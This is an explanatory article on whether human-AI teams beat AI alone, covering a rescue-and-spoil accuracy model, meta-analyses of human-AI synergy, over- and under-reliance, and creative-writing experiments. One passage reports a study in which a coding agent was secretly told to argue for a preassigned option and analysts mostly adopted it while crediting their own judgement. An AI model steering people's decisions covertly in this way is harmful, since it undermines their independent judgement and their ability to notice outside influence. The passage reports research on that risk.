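| Overcooked, simulations (Carroll and colleagues) | Two AIs, simulated person with AI | Self-play agents: no. Human-aware agents: yes in one role in one kitchen |
| Overcooked, live players (Carroll and colleagues) | Two people, person with AI | Not compared directly; with a human-aware agent, the team beat two people in some kitchens |
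| Hanabi, learning agents (published scores) | Two AIs, person with AI | No, by 8 to 15 points out of 25 |
| Hanabi, Intentional AI (published scores) | Two AIs, person with AI, two people | Yes, by 2.4 points, but it scored below two people |
| Go (Wang and colleagues) | KataGo against an attacking program; superhuman engines against expert players | Not tested, as the people played against the engines |

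## Why does adding a person to a stronger AI often make the result worse?

Someone who supervises a Go engine saves some games by correcting its blunders and loses others by replacing good moves with worse ones. The same tradeoff applies to any task in which a person can change the AI's answer.

### Rescuing and spoiling

Let A be the probability that the AI alone gives the right answer. Two rates describe what happens to its answers when a person joins:

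- The rescue rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the team turns into right ones.
- The spoil rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the team turns into wrong ones.

The team gets an item right if the AI was right and the person didn't spoil the answer, or if the AI was wrong and the person rescued it:

P(team) = A × (1 − spoil rate) + (1 − A) × (rescue rate)

Subtracting the AI's own score gives the person's effect:

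P(team) − A = (rescue rate) × (1 − A) − (spoil rate) × A

So the person helps only if (rescue rate) × (1 − A) is greater than (spoil rate) × A.

Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 items. The person fixes 3 of its 10 errors, a rescue rate of 30%, and spoils 6 of its 90 correct answers, a spoil rate of 6.7%. The team scores 90 + 3 − 6 = 87. The person was more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but still lowered the score because the AI had nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

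Dividing both sides of the condition by A shows that the spoil rate must be less than (1 − A)/A times the rescue rate.

| AI's accuracy (A) | Spoil rate must be below | Limit for a person who rescues 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2/3 of the rescue rate | 20% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 of the rescue rate | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1/9 of the rescue rate | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 1/19 of the rescue rate | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 1/99 of the rescue rate | 0.3% |

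If an AI gets 990 of 1,000 answers right and a person checking them corrects three of the 10 wrong ones, the team beats the AI alone only if the person spoils at most two of the right ones. As the AI improves, a team can therefore reach Cowen's "flip point" even if the person's skill never changes.

The condition also explains why augmentation is much more common than synergy. The AI helps the person if the same condition holds with their roles swapped, so that A is the person's accuracy. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, unaided workers judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly. At that accuracy, the AI's advice helps as long as the share of their right answers it ruins is less than 82% of the share of their wrong answers it repairs. Advice can easily meet this condition even when the person doesn't meet the much stricter one for improving on the AI.

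### Which disagreements to win

How well a team can do depends on where its members disagree. Suppose that on a task with two options, an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 items, they will disagree on about 34, with the AI right on 27 and the person right on 7. If the team always sided with whoever was right, it would score 97, which is 7 more than the AI would alone. But the AI is right in about four out of five disagreements, so the team has to recognise the exceptions to benefit from the person, as in the simulations with Maia and Leela.

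When the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, they gain less by working together. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 items and the person on 70, but the person is right on only 2 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. Even if the team always chose the right answer when the two disagreed, it would get only 92 right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) bases a mathematical theory of two-option decisions on the correlation between the members' errors and on their "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning how reliably each is more confident when right than when wrong.

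### When quality is graded

A slogan or a story is better or worse rather than right or wrong, so counting rescues and spoils is no longer enough. Their size matters too. The change in average quality is

(share improved) × (average improvement) − (share worsened) × (average loss).

Suppose an AI writes 100 slogans and a person edits nine of them. Three improve by 4 points each on a ten-point scale, and six get worse by 1 point each. The counts are the same as in the example above, but the total score rises by 12 − 6 = 6 points. If the three improvements were 1 point each and the six losses were 4 points each, the total would fall by 24 − 3 = 21 points.

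A person also has more chances to improve an AI's work when quality is a matter of degree. If an AI gets 99 items out of 100 right, the person can correct only one, whereas nearly every acceptable story could be better. An edit can also make a story worse, and the writer has no answer key to check it against. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), research on people who trust AI too much has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with correct and incorrect options. That definition of error does not cover a writer who accepts a dull sentence from an AI.

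### The 2024 meta-analysis

The condition allows synergy, but whether teams achieve it has to be tested. For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the team. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

| What they compared | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
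|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Where the AI was stronger, it still helped people a great deal, with an augmentation of 0.74. Since synergy is augmentation minus the AI's lead, the AI's lead must have been about 0.74 + 0.54 = 1.3 standard deviations. Teams therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the person and the AI. (This is only a rough figure, because the two averages come from separate calculations.)

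Vaccaro and colleagues blame the losses where the AI was stronger on people's poor judgement of when to override it. The losses may also have occurred because the person, then the weaker member of the team, usually made the final decision. This was the arrangement in more than 95% of all the systems they studied, with the person deciding after seeing the AI's output. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because hardly any of them let the AI make the final decision.

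The researchers' choice of baseline makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. They compared each team with the higher scorer in that experiment, either the person or the AI. When the two are close, chance partly decides which scores higher, and the higher score tends to be slightly inflated. This inflation is much smaller when one is far ahead, so it is unlikely to account for much of the −0.54.

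Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results. They argue that any such bias would favour studies showing gains, so it could not have produced an average loss. A more serious limitation is that the results varied greatly, and about 98% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular task.

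### Are creation tasks an exception?

The creation-task estimate of +0.19 comes from only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero. Creation tasks did less badly than decision tasks, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the evidence that they achieved synergy is weaker. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), went further, stating that in many creative tasks, collaborations often did better than the best of people or AI working independently. Its examples included summarising social media posts and answering questions in a chat, so the +0.19 is not an average for fiction or art.

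Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit teams because they combine inspiration, which people are good at, with a lot of routine work, such as filling in an image's background, which AI can do as well or better. This is plausible, but the AI systems of 2020 to 2023 may also have had a smaller lead over people in producing text and images than in classifying things. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they tested task type and relative strength in separate regressions. If creation tasks split into human and machine parts, the team advantage could last, but if it came from the AI's smaller lead, it should fade as models improve.

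### AutoAnalysis

Two years later, the same researchers used AI to do a meta-analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes AI agents that search for papers, screen them, read them and extract the numbers, then repeat the process as new studies appear. The new sample includes only studies of generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and hardly overlaps with the earlier one, which consisted mostly of studies of simple classifiers.

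By 26 October 2026, the agents had gone through 15,495 records and included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy estimate is based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because experiments no longer needed an AI-only condition to be included. More than nine in ten of the comparisons therefore can't be used to tell whether adding a person to the AI improved the result.

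Synergy was no better with generative AI than with the older systems, but it was not clearly worse either, since the confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap substantially. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the estimate shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant (p = 0.004). The pooled measures include speed as well as accuracy and creative quality. If some of the 171 comparisons concern speed, the AI alone would easily have been faster, and those comparisons would lower the average without measuring the quality of the work.

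People alone and AI alone performed about equally well on creation tasks, but the AI did much better on decision tasks. That fits the idea that creation tasks did better in 2024 because the AI had less of a lead. In their discussion, the researchers do not repeat the earlier finding that creation tasks produced more synergy. They instead link synergy to division of labour, in which the person and the AI handle different parts of the task (p = 0.031).

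That link is weak evidence. In analyses they call exploratory, the researchers tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so a few p-values around 0.03 would be unsurprising even if none of the factors mattered. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as using more carefully designed tasks.

The automation also adds risks. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they called a sanity check. They also had a model from a different company re-examine 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes among the extracted numbers. Finding no errors in 30 papers does not rule out errors in as many as one paper in ten, and two models may misread the same passage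 in the same way.

The quality of the underlying studies is another concern. Four of the twelve reviews that supplied the project's starting papers were about education, and *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in that field. AutoAnalysis went back to the original experiments, so it would not have copied the reviews' calculation errors, but it may have included weak experiments. Most of those would affect the augmentation estimate, since few studies had an AI-only condition.

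The results also probably lag behind the technology. The project includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually take many months to be published, so most participants probably used models well behind those of October 2026. Better models raise A and make the rescue-and-spoil condition harder to meet. But people may defer more to a model they know to be good, which would bring the team's score closer to the AI's.

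### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Vaccaro and colleagues mention over-reliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right) as possible reasons for the losses they found. Someone who accepts every answer rescues none of the AI's wrong answers and spoils none of its right ones, so the team scores exactly what the AI scores. Over-reliance can therefore prevent synergy, but it can't make a team score lower than the AI. If the AI's answers are the same with and without the person, a team can only score lower by spoiling more answers than it rescues. Excessive trust is thus a poor explanation for the negative averages in decision tasks, which under-reliance must have caused.

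*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how strong under-reliance can be. It compares two ways of using an AI across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the usual method, people saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the tie-breaker method, a person and the AI decided separately, and a second person chose between their answers if they disagreed. When the AI was right, the tie-breaker method was right 10.4 percentage points more often than people with advice and 15.9 points more often than people without it, so correct advice raised people's accuracy by only about 5.5 points. People seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them, whereas tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, often sided with the AI.

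Even this better method stops working once the AI is far enough ahead. With two options and independent errors, the two people correct an AI error only if both are right, and overturn a correct AI answer only if both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, they correct 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the AI's errors and overturn 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of its correct answers. This raises the accuracy of a 77% accurate AI to about 81%, but lowers that of a 90% accurate AI to about 87%. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 84%. One of these people deciding alone would beat the AI only if its accuracy were below 70%, so the procedure extends the range in which people are useful.

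People may rely too little on AI in games too. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) tested an AI adviser for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation. Players were fairly cautious about its advice, and even novices did not follow it blindly. Whether this caution hurt their play depends on how often the advice was better than their own plans.

The clearest example of over-reliance in a game comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which people played a quiz with AI teammates. They made an initial guess and could then switch to an AI's answer. Some made what the paper calls a "bad switch", giving up a correct answer for an AI's incorrect one. A bad switch lowers the person's score, but it doesn't leave them worse off than the AI they followed, which was also wrong. Switches from a wrong answer to a right one were much more common.

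The quiz is also a counterexample to the usual pattern. People on their own got slightly more than a third of the questions right, a randomly chosen AI got a little over half, and the teams got 81.7%. Picking the best AI on the team for each question with hindsight would have scored about 75%. So a person who is much weaker than the AI can still be part of a team that beats it. The players could compare two AI answers, much as freestyle chess players compared engines, instead of only accepting or rejecting one.

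It is hard to explain why people beat the hindsight choice by as much as they did. If that choice was right whenever either AI was right, people could beat it only with answers that matched neither AI. Those made up 7.7% of final answers, so almost all of them would have had to be correct to produce that margin. People often built such answers from material the AIs had supplied, which could explain why some were unusually good.

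### Planted errors in creative tasks

In creative work, researchers can measure reliance on AI by planting bad suggestions. *Tailored to you* (2026) used a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for a paperclip. An assistant offered participants twenty ideas, ten of them impossible, and the researchers counted how many impossible ones each person submitted. Participants knew that copying suggestions carried no penalty, so someone who submitted many impossible ideas might have trusted the AI or just not bothered to check.

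*Think Before You Accept* (2026) uses a more balanced design. In the main comparison, 129 students decided whether to accept each of eight AI suggestions, four sound and four flawed, for improving a proposal they had written. About half had to justify their decisions in writing. Because each student saw both kinds of suggestion, the study can measure how often students rejected flawed suggestions (the rescue rate) and how often they rejected sound ones (the spoil rate).

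Studies like this can overstate the value of checking. Suppose students reject 60% of the flawed suggestions and 20% of the sound ones. When half of the suggestions are flawed, their judgement raises the share of correct outcomes from 50% to 70%. When only one in ten is flawed, the same students lower it from 90% to 78%. A warning or a justification exercise that makes people more suspicious usually raises both rejection rates, so it could improve results in the laboratory but worsen them when people use a good AI. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a realistic share of errors to find out whether it does.

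Explaining an AI's advice may not help people tell good advice from bad. In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux, a researcher who studied how people judge proposed solutions to problems, described a "human oversight paradox" in which explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations in general, and especially its recommendations to reject a solution. This is over-reliance only when the recommendation is wrong, but someone who wrongly rejects an idea is unlikely to discover the mistake because nobody develops the idea.

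### Knowing when one is right

People can raise the rescue rate without raising the spoil rate only if they know which items they are likely to get right. Their own confidence, the obvious guide, becomes a poor one if they form an opinion with the AI's help and then treat that opinion as independent.

*Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes a related experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. Fifty experienced data analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated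 a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

Few of the analysts seemed to notice how much of their reasoning came from the agent. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% said the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The analysts who had followed the agent most closely were about as confident as the rest, so their confidence did not indicate how much of their reasoning was their own. The experiment does not measure how well people judge their own accuracy, because both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake.

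In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an AI that offered opinionated suggestions felt in control because they could reject or edit them, but the suggestions still influenced which ideas they chose to write about. If an AI has already shaped a writer's view of what the piece should contain, the writer will tend to overlook the same problems as the AI and will fix less of its bad work.

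People can also lack confidence in their own knowledge. In the quiz, even players who were highly confident in their first answer kept it only 38.1% of the time. That may have been sensible, since players got only about a third of the questions right when they played alone, but to judge this we would need to know how often the confident answers were right.

### Is the usual process to blame?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most experiments used a poor process for combining people and AI, in which the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then chooses between the two. For synergy, they write, people must be better at some parts of a task, the AI must be better at others, and the team must give each part to whoever does it best. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone said that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson. He recommended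 redesigning the whole process of working together rather than merely dividing up subtasks.

Under the rescue-and-spoil condition, dividing the work has a clear advantage, because a person who never touches the parts that the AI does better can't spoil them. The evidence for this was very limited in 2024, when only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87. The association that the researchers found two years later also suggests that dividing the work helps. But it can't help if the AI is better at every part and the person adds nothing to any of them.

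Defenders of collaboration can always blame a negative result on how the person and the AI worked together. To test that explanation, researchers would have to specify a better process in advance and compare a team using it with the AI alone.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 items and no practice. Only ten papers had conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each item. In the others, people had no direct way to learn when to trust the AI.

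Synergy averaged −0.17 without such feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30, but that estimate came from just 24 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.18 to +0.48. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomly vary it.

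Their argument fits freestyle chess, where one of the 2005 winners had learned from thousands of engine games, each with a clear result. It is less encouraging for creative work. Berger and colleagues accept that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback, and a writer who keeps one of ten AI-drafted openings rarely finds out how readers would have liked the other nine.

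## Does a person working with AI produce better creative work than AI alone?

Three recent experiments, one with memes and two with short stories, tested for synergy in creative work by asking strangers to rate work by people, by AI and by the two together. The combined work did not score significantly higher than the AI's own in any of them. These experiments test for synergy more directly than Vaccaro and colleagues' average for creation tasks, which was too imprecise to show whether teams do better or worse than AI alone.

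### Memes

Wu, Weber and Müller (2025), in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, had 98 people write captions for popular meme pictures on the topics of work, food and sport. About half worked unaided. The others could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and any captions it suggested went straight into their list of ideas. After up to five minutes on a picture, each person chose three favourites. For the AI-only condition, Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each picture and asked for 20 captions on the topic. They compared 150 memes from each condition, all using the same five pictures and three topics. Another 98 people each rated 50 randomly chosen memes for humour, creativity and how likely they would be to share them.

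On average, memes made by GPT-4o alone scored higher than those of unaided people for humour, creativity and sharing. They also scored higher than the teams' memes for humour and creativity, which means synergy was negative on those two scales, but the difference for sharing was not significant. The teams did no better than unaided people on any scale, so the experiment found no augmentation in quality. People with the chatbot did come up with more captions, and they reported less effort.

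The teams' result is surprising because they could have submitted GPT-4o's captions unchanged. Either people didn't choose its better captions or they never saw them. Light use of the chatbot probably partly explains this. Fewer than half of the participants went back to it repeatedly, and only six had more than eight exchanges. Wu and colleagues had also limited the chatbot to three ideas per reply, but asked for 20 at a time in the AI-only condition. The experiment is therefore better evidence about casual use of a chatbot than about what a determined writer could do with one.

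The AI's advantage came mainly from the memes about work. For food and for sport, the three conditions did not differ significantly on any scale. But each condition had only 50 memes per topic, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

### Stories

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories down a chain of contributors. Each story went from plan to draft, then through two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each step, in others GPT-4 Turbo did every step, and in mixed chains people did one kind of step and the AI did the rest. The data cover 333 contributors and 427 versions of stories. Four untrained readers rated each version for creativity from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written it.

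The AI-only chains averaged 5.10 and the human-only chains 4.35. The final stories from the mixed chains averaged between 4.54 and 5.33, depending on which step people took, and none of the four arrangements differed significantly from AI alone. People may still have made a difference. Each arrangement had only 22 to 24 complete chains, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest-scoring one ran from 5.08 to 5.59, so Li and colleagues would probably have missed a gain or loss of a quarter of a point.

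They also dropped 40 of the 467 stories because a contributor admitted using AI, imported the text without typing it or seemed to have copied it, or because the story built on such a contribution. Other researchers who recruit writers online face the same problem. If people in a human-only condition secretly use AI, both the AI's lead over people and the benefit of working with it can look smaller than they are.

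*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) compared stories written in human-only, AI-only (GPT-4o) and mixed networks. Each network was a grid of 25 places, and all began with the same short story. In each of 25 rounds, the writer at each place picked a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. On a five-point scale for creativity, the AI-only stories averaged 3.57, the human-only stories 2.48 and the mixed stories 2.33. Synergy, the mixed score minus the AI-only score, was therefore −1.24.

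Replacing some AI stories with human ones does not fully explain this loss. If people and GPT-4o had written as well in the mixed network as they did separately, its average would have been about 3.0. Shiiku and colleagues give a single score for the mixed network, so it is unclear whose stories lowered it. They found that people tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o on its own moved towards dreams and the cosmos. Everyone had the same instruction, to elaborate creatively on the story, but people may have thought this meant staying close to the original. If raters considered departures from the original more creative, part of the AI's lead came from this difference.

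The experiment is also a weaker test than one would expect with 879 participants. Each condition seems to have had only one network, since 25 places over 25 rounds make 625 contributions, exactly the number in the human-only condition. Stories in a network build on earlier ones, so one early story that spreads widely can shift the average for all later stories. The people in the mixed network also took turns with the AI instead of using it to improve their own work, which is not quite the centaur model.

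### What the meta-analyses compare

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. A positive g in the table means that the AI, or the people using it, did better than unaided people.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity: AI alone against people alone | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
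| Creativity: people with AI against people alone | 21 | +0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| Variety: people with AI against people alone | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

None of these studies compares people with AI to AI alone, but subtracting the AI's lead over people from the gain people get from AI gives a rough figure for synergy. If people and AI are about equal, as the −0.05 suggests, the whole gain of 0.27 counts as synergy. But Holzner and colleagues found signs that results favourable to AI were missing from the literature. A standard correction for missing studies gave the AI a lead of 0.36 (0.13 to 0.60), which would make synergy 0.27 − 0.36 = −0.09. The correction may be wrong, because it relies on lopsided results as evidence of missing studies, and the results could also be lopsided because some studies tested much weaker models.

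The average of −0.05 also draws on a narrower set of studies than its 100 comparisons suggest. One article, *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans*, supplied 52 of them. Another supplied 12, more than half of which involved small early models such as Alpaca and Dolly. Holzner and colleagues checked their result by removing one comparison at a time, which cannot show how much it depends on the 52 from a single article.

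The results for particular groups are less encouraging for teams. GPT-4 alone did about 0.5 better than people, but people working with it showed no significant gain. Non-experts benefited most from AI, gaining 0.65, but AI alone outscored non-experts working without it by 0.92. Subtracting 0.92 from 0.65 as a rough estimate, their synergy would be −0.27.

Holzner and colleagues nevertheless advise organisations to bring AI into creative work "but only by pairing it with employees". That advice requires evidence that the pair beats the AI alone, but they cite *An empirical investigation of the impact of ChatGPT on creativity* as finding no significant gain from adding people to AI-generated content. Five of their 28 articles, including that one, reported results for both AI alone and people with AI, and Wu and colleagues' meme study had all three conditions. Holzner and colleagues could have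 used those six articles to test synergy directly.

The estimated loss of variety is large, but it comes from only four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's experiment on story writing, and it compares people who use AI with people who don't. Adding a person to an AI can increase variety. On Li and colleagues' measure, where 0 means the stories are identical in meaning, the AI chains scored 0.19, the mixed chains 0.21 to 0.40 and the human chains 0.53.

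*Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (2025), de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 17 studies and 115 effect sizes, found a small advantage for AI over humans that was not statistically significant. A few studies with very large effects accounted for AI's apparent lead in originality. The meta-analysis did not include human-AI teams, so it is relevant to synergy only because it estimates how far AI leads people working alone. The non-significant difference does not prove that people and AI are equal, and newer models may have a real lead, since the meta-analysis covered only GPT-4 and its predecessors.

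### Studies without a clear AI-only condition

For *The Crowdless Future?* (2024), Boussioux, Lane and colleagues collected business ideas for the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of discarding them. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, gives the main figures. A crowd of 148 people produced 125 usable ideas in 2,520 person-hours, while a single researcher using GPT-4 produced 730 in 5.5 hours. The crowd's ideas averaged 3.51 for novelty. The researcher's averaged 3.23 when each came from a fresh GPT-4 session, and 3.47 when the researcher continued one conversation and asked for ideas that differed from one another.

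Boussioux and colleagues describe this as a partnership between a person and an AI, and Holzner and colleagues classed it as a comparison of people with AI against people alone. But the researcher only wrote prompts, as Wu and colleagues did in a condition they called AI-only. If the fresh sessions count as AI alone and the continuing conversations as a team, the team did 0.24 better than the AI on novelty but fell just short of the crowd, so there was no synergy. A person may not be needed even for that gain, since a program could send the request for different ideas.

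*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. It randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, and gave each pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. People with an AI partner made 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs. Raters thought the text of their ads was better and the images worse. In total, though, a human pair still made about a third more ads than a person with an AI.

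Ju and Aral acknowledge that they had no condition in which people worked alone. The AI did not work alone either, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI, not augmentation or synergy. An AI-only condition would have been easy to add, because the agent could already do everything a participant could except submit an ad. People who left more of the work to the AI ended up with better text, which suggests that the AI might have written well alone. But people chose how much to delegate, and those who delegated more may have differed in other ways.

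*AI and jobs* also describes a field experiment in which individuals with AI matched human-only teams, and teams with AI were three times as likely to produce a solution in the top 10%. That is a large improvement, but the AI might have produced some of those solutions alone.

Research on art and music often has a purpose other than comparing human-AI teams with AI alone. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) examines 62 articles from 2015 to 2023 on systems that take an active part in artistic work. It concentrates on how much control the systems give users and how far users trust them and feel they own the results. Testing some of these systems without a person would make little sense. One adds subtle melodies when an improvising musician's engagement drops, so without the musician there would be no performance to rate.

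### Could a second AI take the person's place?

If a person improves an AI's work by criticising it, another AI might be able to do the same. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, tested pairs of AIs on three problems: how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, what to do about disruptive staff parties and how society could save water. They compared four ways of producing a solution:

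- A single GPT-4 gave one answer.
- One GPT-4 proposed an idea and another criticised it and scored it out of 10. The first then revised it until the score reached 10.
- Two copies of GPT-4 took turns to criticise and revise an idea until one of them gave it 10.
- Two people worked together in an online chat.

Three trained judges rated the 1,212 solutions. Both kinds of AI pair scored higher for creativity than the human pairs on all three problems. They also beat the single GPT-4 on the cafeteria and water problems and roughly matched it on the party problem. On the water problem, the single GPT-4, which had only one attempt, did no better than the human pairs (p = 0.73), but the same model was clearly ahead after about four rounds of exchange.

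No condition paired a person with an AI. Luan and colleagues gave a chatbot to a few people who were left without a partner, but discarded their results. The study therefore can't show whether an AI critic is as good as a human one, but it suggests a harder test for teams. In Hanabi and Overcooked, the right comparison for a mixed pair is a pair of AIs. Likewise, if a person spends several rounds improving an AI's idea, the AI-only condition should have a second AI improve the idea for the same number of rounds.

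Luan and colleagues did not test a single GPT-4 that revised its own idea, so it is unclear how much the second AI contributed. The extra rounds alone might explain the result, although extra rounds do not always help. In Li and colleagues' AI chains, two rounds of review and revision barely changed the creativity ratings. The human pairs were also a fairly weak comparison. Luan and colleagues note that people in groups may censor themselves or settle too early on a safe idea, so two people working separately might have done better.

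Results depend on the model as well as the instructions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that readers preferred writing by a model trained this way to writing by expert humans. A general-purpose chatbot that follows one plain instruction may do much worse. The experiments with memes, stories, business ideas and advertisements all used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, so newer models should raise the AI-only scores.

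### Who judges the work

Averaging a crowd's ratings favours work that few people dislike. Wu and colleagues think this helped GPT-4o, which had probably learned the kinds of humour most common in its training data. Their raters came from 29 countries, so a joke that only nurses find funny would score badly, even though it would suit a hospital newsletter.

Experts may notice faults that casual readers miss, but their methods don't always suit the work. Li and colleagues adapted some of their questions from the Torrance Tests of Creative Writing, in which experts assess professionally edited stories of about 1,000 words or more. Their experiment's stories were much shorter, so they reduced the tests to a few simple ratings by untrained readers. Luan and colleagues trained their judges and had them meet to settle extreme disagreements. That makes the scores more consistent, but the employees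 who would eat in the cafeteria might still disagree with them.

AI judges are cheap, but their scores in Luan and colleagues' experiment could not be used to compare the finished ideas. Each AI pair worked on an idea until it scored 10 out of 10, so every finished idea had the same score. Human judges still saw differences. On the water problem, they found ideas from a proposer and a critic more useful than ideas from two AIs with identical roles. Some of the studies that Holzner and colleagues pooled scored ideas automatically by how far their meaning was from that of the starting object or word. This method can measure how unusual an idea is, but not whether it would work.

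Ju and Aral also tested their advertisements on the public by running about 2,000 of them on the social network X, which displayed them 4.9 million times. Ads with better-rated text tended to attract more clicks, and people who clicked on them spent longer on the report. Ads with better-rated images tended to cost less per click, though the evidence for these links was weak. Overall, ads from human pairs and from people working with AI performed about equally well, so the AI teams' better text gave them no clear advantage with the public.

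The result also depends on what the judges are asked to rate. In *GenAI and Creative Problem Solving*, a set of slides about the crowdsourcing study, Boussioux (2024) reported that the ideas produced with GPT-4 were more valuable and the crowd's ideas were more novel. The crowd also led among the most novel ideas.

### The average and the best

How good the best item in a batch is likely to be depends on how many items there are and how much they vary in quality. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best of n items is

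average + c(n) × standard deviation,

where c(n) is about 0.85 for three items and 1.54 for ten. Suppose an AI's slogans average 7 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a team's average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1. In batches of three, the AI's best slogan should score about 7.4, slightly more than the team's. In batches of ten, the AI's best should score about 7.8 and the team's about 8.0. A group whose work is more uneven can therefore lose on the average and win on the best item, if the batch is large enough. Boussioux's slides describe the crowd's ideas in these terms, with more variation in quality at both ends.

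An AI can make up for this by producing more. In the example, it would need about 33 slogans to match the best of the team's ten, and it could write them in a minute or two. But that number assumes each slogan is independent of the others. If the slogans are as alike as the stories from Li and colleagues' AI chains, the extra ones will add less.

Wu and colleagues emphasise the best memes in their experiment. Although the AI's memes were better on average, of the four memes rated most creative, two came from unaided people, two from teams and none from AI alone. From this and similar results for humour and sharing, they conclude that people can still be wittier than AI. Four memes are too few to show that, because even if all three conditions were equally likely to produce a top meme, AI alone would have none of the top four about 20% of the time. Each meme also had only about 11 ratings,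 so some probably reached the top because they happened to have generous raters. Researchers could check this by having new people rate the top memes from each condition.

The table shows what each study compared.

| Study | Conditions | Main result | Does it test synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | People, GPT-4o, people with GPT-4o (memes) | AI alone beat teams for humour and creativity; no significant difference for sharing | Yes: negative on two of three scales |
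| Li and colleagues | People, GPT-4 Turbo, four kinds of mixed chain (stories) | AI 5.10, people 4.35, mixed 4.54 to 5.33 out of 7 | Yes: no significant difference from AI alone |
| Shiiku and colleagues | People, GPT-4o, mixed network (stories) | AI 3.57, people 2.48, mixed 2.33 out of 5 | Yes, for turn-taking in what seems to be one network per condition: negative |
| Holzner and colleagues | AI against people; people with AI against people | g = −0.05 and +0.27 for creativity; −0.86 for variety with AI | No |
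| *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* | AI against people | Small, non-significant advantage for AI | No |
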